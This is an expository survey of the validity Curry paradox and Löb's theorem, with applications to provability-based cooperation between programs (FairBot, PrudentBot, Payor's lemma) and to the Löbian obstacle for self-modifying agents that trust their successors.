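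Ordinary reasoning depends heavily on transitivity. Mathematicians, for example, prove a lemma once and then use it as a premise elsewhere. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, including Ripley, say in *Reaching transparent truth* that transitivity fails only in paradoxical cases, so mathematicians who don't use the special rules for truth can go on as before. When we do use those rules, we may not know which sentences are safe, so we may not know when we can chain two arguments together. Field's restriction on conditional proof raises a similar problem.

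A more serious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Shapiro and Field, doesn't rely on transitivity. Ripley grants that P follows from V. But V is the claim that P follows from V, so V is true. If P is "0 = 1", an absurdity follows from a truth.

Ripley can point out that "provable" here means only "undeniable", and that we shouldn't strictly accept V. But the objection starts from Ripley's own statement that P follows from V, not from the provability of V. Anyone who makes that statement to explain the theory seems to have asserted V.

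### Does any kind of validity obey both rules?

Roy Cook argued in 2014 that logical validity produces no such paradox. The derivation of P from V uses validity detachment, a rule about the word "valid" and not a law of logic. So lines 1 to 3 don't show that P follows from V by logic alone, and we can't infer at line 4 that the argument is logically valid.

In *The Cut-Free Approach and the Admissibility-Curry*, Hlobil describes a more general reason, also due to Cook. A sentence such as Val(V, P) applies a two-place predicate to two names, as "Ann is taller than Bob" does. Truths of logic stay true however we replace their non-logical words, and no sentence of this form does. Val(V, P) is therefore not a truth of logic, so validity proof must fail for this notion of validity.

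We could mean something broader by "valid", such as "provable from the standard axioms of mathematics". Field (2017), in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, examines several such definitions and finds none on which both rules hold. If Val describes the system we are reasoning in, validity proof holds. But validity detachment would then allow the system to prove "if A is provable, then A" for every A, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that. If we reason in a stronger system than the one Val describes, validity detachment can hold, but validity proof fails because the stronger system proves things that the weaker one doesn't.

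Beall and Murzi combine the two rules in a single schema: Val(A, B) is provable if and only if B follows from A. The schema looks as natural as the equivalence between A and "A is true". Field points out that it doesn't yield validity detachment, because it lets us conclude that B follows from A only once we have proved Val(A, B), and at line 3 we have only assumed Val(V, P). Field also uses the argument about truth and absurdity against validity detachment. Validity detachment and structural contraction are together enough to show that P follows from V. If Val means just what we mean by "follows", V is then true and implies an absurdity, so we must reject one of these two rules.

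Opponents reply that logical validity is too narrow. "Melbourne is bigger than Darwin" follows from "Melbourne is bigger than Brisbane" and "Brisbane is bigger than Darwin", though not by logic alone. Hlobil notes that Ripley, in particular, can't retreat to logical validity. Ripley explains the meanings of words by the arguments they make valid, so he needs a notion that covers every word, including "valid". Murzi and Rossi (2021) also defend naive validity, which obeys both rules, as a legitimate notion. They take the paradox to show a real limit on what a theory can express if it keeps all the usual structural rules.

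Beall and Murzi also ask why someone who revises logic to save naive truth should give up naive validity so easily. One answer is a hierarchy of validity predicates, each covering arguments that involve only the ones below it. Whittle objected in 2004 that dialetheists were supposed to make hierarchies unnecessary. Field replies that a hierarchy for validity would do far less damage than one for truth. He seems right about everyday speech, since few people need "valid" the way Dean and Nixon need "true".

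Field has the stronger argument here, because the paradox needs a single notion that obeys both rules, and the main evidence for such a notion is that the rules sound right. But the evidence for naive truth is much the same, so Field's position is harder to defend than that of a classical logician, who can doubt both notions.

### Inferences between inferences

Transitivity and structural contraction are metainferences, which lead from the validity of some arguments to the validity of another, rather than from sentences to a sentence. Ripley's and Zardini's logics are substructural, meaning that each rejects one of these metainferences. We might therefore expect a complete theory of validity to state which metainferences hold.

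Eduardo Barrio, Lucas Rosenblatt and Diego Tajer argue that Ripley's approach can't do this correctly. As Hlobil explains, adding the two validity rules lets the theory prove a sentence that amounts to "if V is provable and P follows from V, then P is provable". That sentence is false of Ripley's theory, because V is provable in it and P follows from V, but P is not provable.

Hlobil answers that hardly anyone can meet this demand. Suppose a theory proves "if A is provable, then B is provable" exactly when that conditional is true. Let M be the sentence "if M is provable, then P is provable".

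1. Assume that the theory proves M. Then, by our supposition, if M is provable, so is P.
2. M is provable by assumption, so P is provable.
3. Dropping the assumption, we conclude that if M is provable, then P is provable.
4. By our supposition, the theory therefore proves M.
5. From lines 3 and 4, the theory proves P.

This is Curry's argument again, but we are now reasoning about the theory from outside, so changing the logic inside the theory makes no difference. To avoid the conclusion, we would have to use a non-classical logic when we study the theory, as Zardini does. Advocates of the nontransitive approach have so far used classical logic for this. Hlobil suggests that if they switched to their own logic, the argument by Barrio and his colleagues would probably fail, because it applies transitivity to a claim that is itself a v-Curry sentence.

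Other logicians reserve Val for ordinary arguments and add a separate predicate, Val₁, for metainferences, another for inferences between metainferences, and so on without end. In *Three Essays on Substructural Approaches to Semantic Paradoxes* (2023), Porter constructs a v-Curry paradox for Val₁ and for each predicate above it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the logical solutions to the original v-Curry, including those that reject structural contraction or transitivity, resolves the one for Val₁. Porter argues that the need to solve the whole series uniformly makes substructural logics less attractive, and that we need a broader idea of what a uniform solution is.

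The replies have partly been about that idea. Barrio and Edson Bezerra (2024) and Federico Pailos (2025) discuss which solutions treat the paradoxes at different levels in the same way. A logician might, for example, reject a form of transitivity at every level. It is debatable whether that would be one solution applied repeatedly or an endless series of separate ones.

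## Why does the same argument become a theorem when "true" is replaced by "provable"?

Provability in a particular formal system is a relative of validity that we can define exactly. The standard example of such a system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If we code sentences and proofs as numbers, PA can express "PA proves A", which we write as □A.

### Henkin's question

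In 1931 Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability in a formal system, and showed that the system cannot prove it if the system is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether the system proves a sentence H that expresses its own provability. Both answers seem coherent, since H is true if the system proves it and false if it doesn't.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. Halbach and Visser (2014) explain in *The Henkin Sentence* that Kreisel accepted any formula that the system proves of exactly the provable sentences. One such formula, "x is provable, or x is this very sentence", gives a trivially provable sentence when applied to itself. Another, "x is provable, and x is not this very sentence", gives a sentence that the system refutes. Henkin objected that these formulas pick out the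 right sentences but don't mean "x is provable".

In his 1955 paper, Löb answered that the system proves H whenever the formula used to express provability meets a few natural conditions. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. He credited both the general theorem and the paradox at the end of the paper to the referee, who was Henkin.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb listed more conditions than he needed. Three are enough:

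- **Necessitation:** if the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- **Distribution:** the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Internal necessitation:** the system proves □A → □□A.

Gödel's method also provides, for any claim P, a Löb sentence L such that the system proves

L ↔ (□L → P).

This is a Curry sentence with □ in place of T. Löb's theorem is that if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P. The proof follows Curry's argument almost line by line.

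| Step | Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(C), assumption | □L, assumption |
| 2 | T(C) → P, by naive truth | □(□L → P), by the equivalence for L, necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | T(C), from step 1 again | □□L, from step 1 by internal necessitation |
| 4 | P, by modus ponens | □P, by distribution |
| 5 | (no step needed) | P, by the hypothesis □P → P |
| 6 | T(C) → P, by conditional proof | □L → P, by conditional proof |
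| 7 | T(C), by naive truth | L, by its equivalence, and then □L, by necessitation |
| 8 | P, by modus ponens | P, by modus ponens |

Both arguments use their assumption twice, at steps 2 and 3, so both rely on contraction. They differ at step 4, where Curry's argument has already reached P but Löb's has reached only □P. Löb's argument stops at □L → □P unless we add the hypothesis □P → P. Curry's argument therefore proves every claim, while Löb's proves only those claims P for which the system can prove □P → P.

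Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. The system proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H.

Necessitation applies only to sentences that the system has proved without assumptions. When Yudkowsky posted the Cartoon Guide in 2008, he added a puzzle that depends on this restriction. Löb's theorem lets us infer P from □P → P, so conditional proof seems to give (□P → P) → P. But if P is unprovable, □P is false, which makes □P → P true. It would follow that every unprovable claim is true, including 2 = 1.

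The mistake is at step 7. If □P → P is only an assumption, then L depends on that assumption, and we can't use necessitation to get □L. Löb's theorem requires the system to have proved □P → P already.

### What a system cannot prove about itself

The soundness schema consists of all sentences of the form □A → A, "if A is provable, then A". Anyone who trusts PA's axioms believes all of these sentences. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only when it also proves A, so if PA proved the whole schema, it would prove every sentence. If PA is consistent, it can't even prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5".

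Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

Gödel noted in 1933 that this case already prevents the system from proving the whole schema. Löb's theorem also specifies exactly which instances the system can prove.

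A stronger system can prove more about a weaker one than the weaker one can prove about itself. Standard set theory, for example, proves the whole soundness schema for PA, but if it is consistent, it can't prove the whole schema for itself.

### Should both proofs fail?

Most logicians accept Löb's proof and reject Curry's because they reject unrestricted naive truth. In an essay in Inference (2021), Priest argues that the two cases are not alike enough to support this verdict. People who restrict naive truth think that some of its instances are untrue. But every instance of the soundness schema for arithmetic is true, and even seems true by definition, since proving something means establishing it.

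An axiom system for arithmetic is supposed to capture the truths of arithmetic, so Priest thinks we should want one that proves the schema. Löb's proof must fail in any such system, or the system would be trivial. Löb's proof is so similar to Curry's that he expects both to fail for the same reason.

The argument might fail at contraction or at modus ponens. Priest finds contraction more dubious, as he does in his own theory of conditionals, but he suspects that arithmetic would lose many standard results without it. He therefore sees more promise in some paraconsistent arithmetics where A → B means "not A, or B" and modus ponens is invalid. They prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic and every instance of the soundness schema. They also prove some contradictions, including Gödel's sentence together with its negation, but they don't prove every sentence. When Priest wrote, it was not known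 whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

In a reply published by Inference, Zach Weber agrees that both proofs should fail but objects to giving up modus ponens. Logicians use mathematical induction to show that these arithmetics contain every ordinary truth, but they reach the conclusion by modus ponens, so the proof is invalid by Priest's own standards. Weber adds that "provable" no longer has its usual meaning in these systems, because without modus ponens we can't derive theorems by ordinary chains of reasoning and can only see from outside that the system contains them.

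Priest could answer that modus ponens fails only when contradictions are involved, so it is safe in an ordinary mathematical proof. But he would then have to show that our reasoning about these arithmetics is free of contradictions, and a dialetheist can't take that for granted.

A classical logician can resist Priest's argument at an earlier point. □A means that A follows from a particular list of axioms, not that someone has established A by some method or other, and we can use a stronger system to establish that those axioms are sound. Weber doubts that this is enough, because establishing that the stronger system is sound requires a still stronger one, and so on without end. The regress is real, but it doesn't affect Löb's theorem, which concerns one system at a time. It is a problem only for the idea of a single notion of proof that covers every acceptable method. That notion would be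 much like naive validity, which has its own Curry paradox.

### Programs that prove things about each other

The Cartoon Guide calls the Santa Claus sentence a "paradoxical analogue of L". Yudkowsky explains that L avoids paradox because it is about proof within a system, not truth.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a program that does the same thing in slightly different code.

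*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It's less obvious what happens when FairBot plays a copy of itself. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of FairBot, F holds if and only if PA proves F, so

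F ↔ □F.

This makes F a Henkin sentence. PA can prove the equivalence from the programs' code, so it proves □F → F. It then proves F by Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

Two FairBots cooperate, even though each would defect if neither found a proof, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program with the opposite rule defects only if PA proves that its opponent will defect. If D is "this program defects against its copy", then D ↔ □D, so by the same reasoning both copies defect.

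The two FairBots don't need the same code. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Since a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B". The programs can use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common to support this argument.

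FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also checking that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It makes this check in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to check that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. With PA+1 for this check, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

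### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot isn't yet a practical program, because a search through all proofs never ends if no proof exists. The natural fix is to search only proofs up to some length k. It may then seem that two copies must defect, because each needs a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no short proof could contain this whole regress.

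Andrew Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which shows that two copies cooperate if k is large enough. The proof uses a sentence like L to reason about what the search would find, so it doesn't have to follow the regress.

We don't yet know how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians to find an explicit threshold for one particular proof system, which includes checking a condition that Critch's theorem assumes. Levine also asks whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. For now, we know that such cooperation is possible but not how much computation it would require.

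Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used the proof assistant Lean to check the theory of bounded programs (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). When an outcome depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, their theorem states the assumed answer as an explicit condition.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use large language models instead of proofs to interpret the opponent's code, because no general method can verify arbitrary programs. This is more practical, but a model's interpretation doesn't provide FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

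### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation, which Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Payor's lemma is that if a system proves □(□A → A) → A, then it proves A. The whole proof takes six lines:

1. A → (□A → A), because a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
2. □A → □(□A → A), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
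3. □(□A → A) → A, by hypothesis.
4. □A → A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□A → A), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. A, from lines 3 and 5 by modus ponens.

The proof constructs no self-referential sentence like L, and it doesn't use internal necessitation. But the lemma starts from a stronger hypothesis than Löb's theorem does, and Löb's theorem could take us straight from line 4 to A. The lemma also has no paradoxical counterpart for truth. If we replace □ with T, naive truth reduces the hypothesis to (A → A) → A. Since A → A is a truism, this is equivalent to A, so we would be assuming what we wanted to prove.

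To apply the lemma to a group, let E be "everyone cooperates". Suppose that each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. Then □(□E → E) → E, which is the lemma's hypothesis with E for A, so E is provable. Critch estimates that this argument is about a third as long as one that first proves Löb's theorem.

A commenter worried that members of the group would also cooperate if they proved that E has no proof, since □E → E is true when □E is false. Payor replied that Löb's theorem rules this out. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that proved some sentence unprovable in it would also prove its own consistency, which a consistent system cannot do.

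Payor's lemma may also be easier than Löb's theorem to extend to agents that are confident of something but can't prove it. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that when cooperation is based on Löb's theorem, small differences in the strength of the agents' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate. It seems these differences shouldn't matter to an agent that is confident in both systems. Löb's theorem is hard to adapt because it fails in theories that assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposes a version of the lemma for this setting, but in May 2026 LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as a possibility.

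### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust another agent that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky mentioned this in 2008 as a possible problem for AI systems that modify themselves. He and Marcello Herreshoff developed the point in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent tiles when it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same.

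Suppose that an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe, and that it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe.

This is an instance of the soundness schema, so the agent can prove it only if it can already prove that b is safe. It would have to approve each of the successor's actions in advance, but one reason to build a more capable successor is that it may find actions and proofs that the original agent couldn't.

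The agent could instead approve a successor with a weaker proof system, whose soundness it can prove. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so the agents would become worse at reasoning with each generation.

Stuart Armstrong objected in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can trust its successor's proofs if it is highly confident that PA is sound, as most mathematicians are, and it doesn't have to prove that PA is sound.

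Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, reply that Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties across generations. They sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best probability-weighted average outcome. Armstrong's objection still makes the obstacle much less important in practice, since few agents need a formal proof before they act. But an agent can avoid Löb's theorem and still build a successor that doesn't share its goals.

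Two recent papers differ on how much a weaker standard of trust can achieve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asks only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which doesn't require a proof of soundness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds a related gap in verifying self-modifications. It argues that the problem isn't statistical, so better measures of whether a change is an improvement can't close the gap, but that restrictions can, such as allowing only a finite set of proposed changes.
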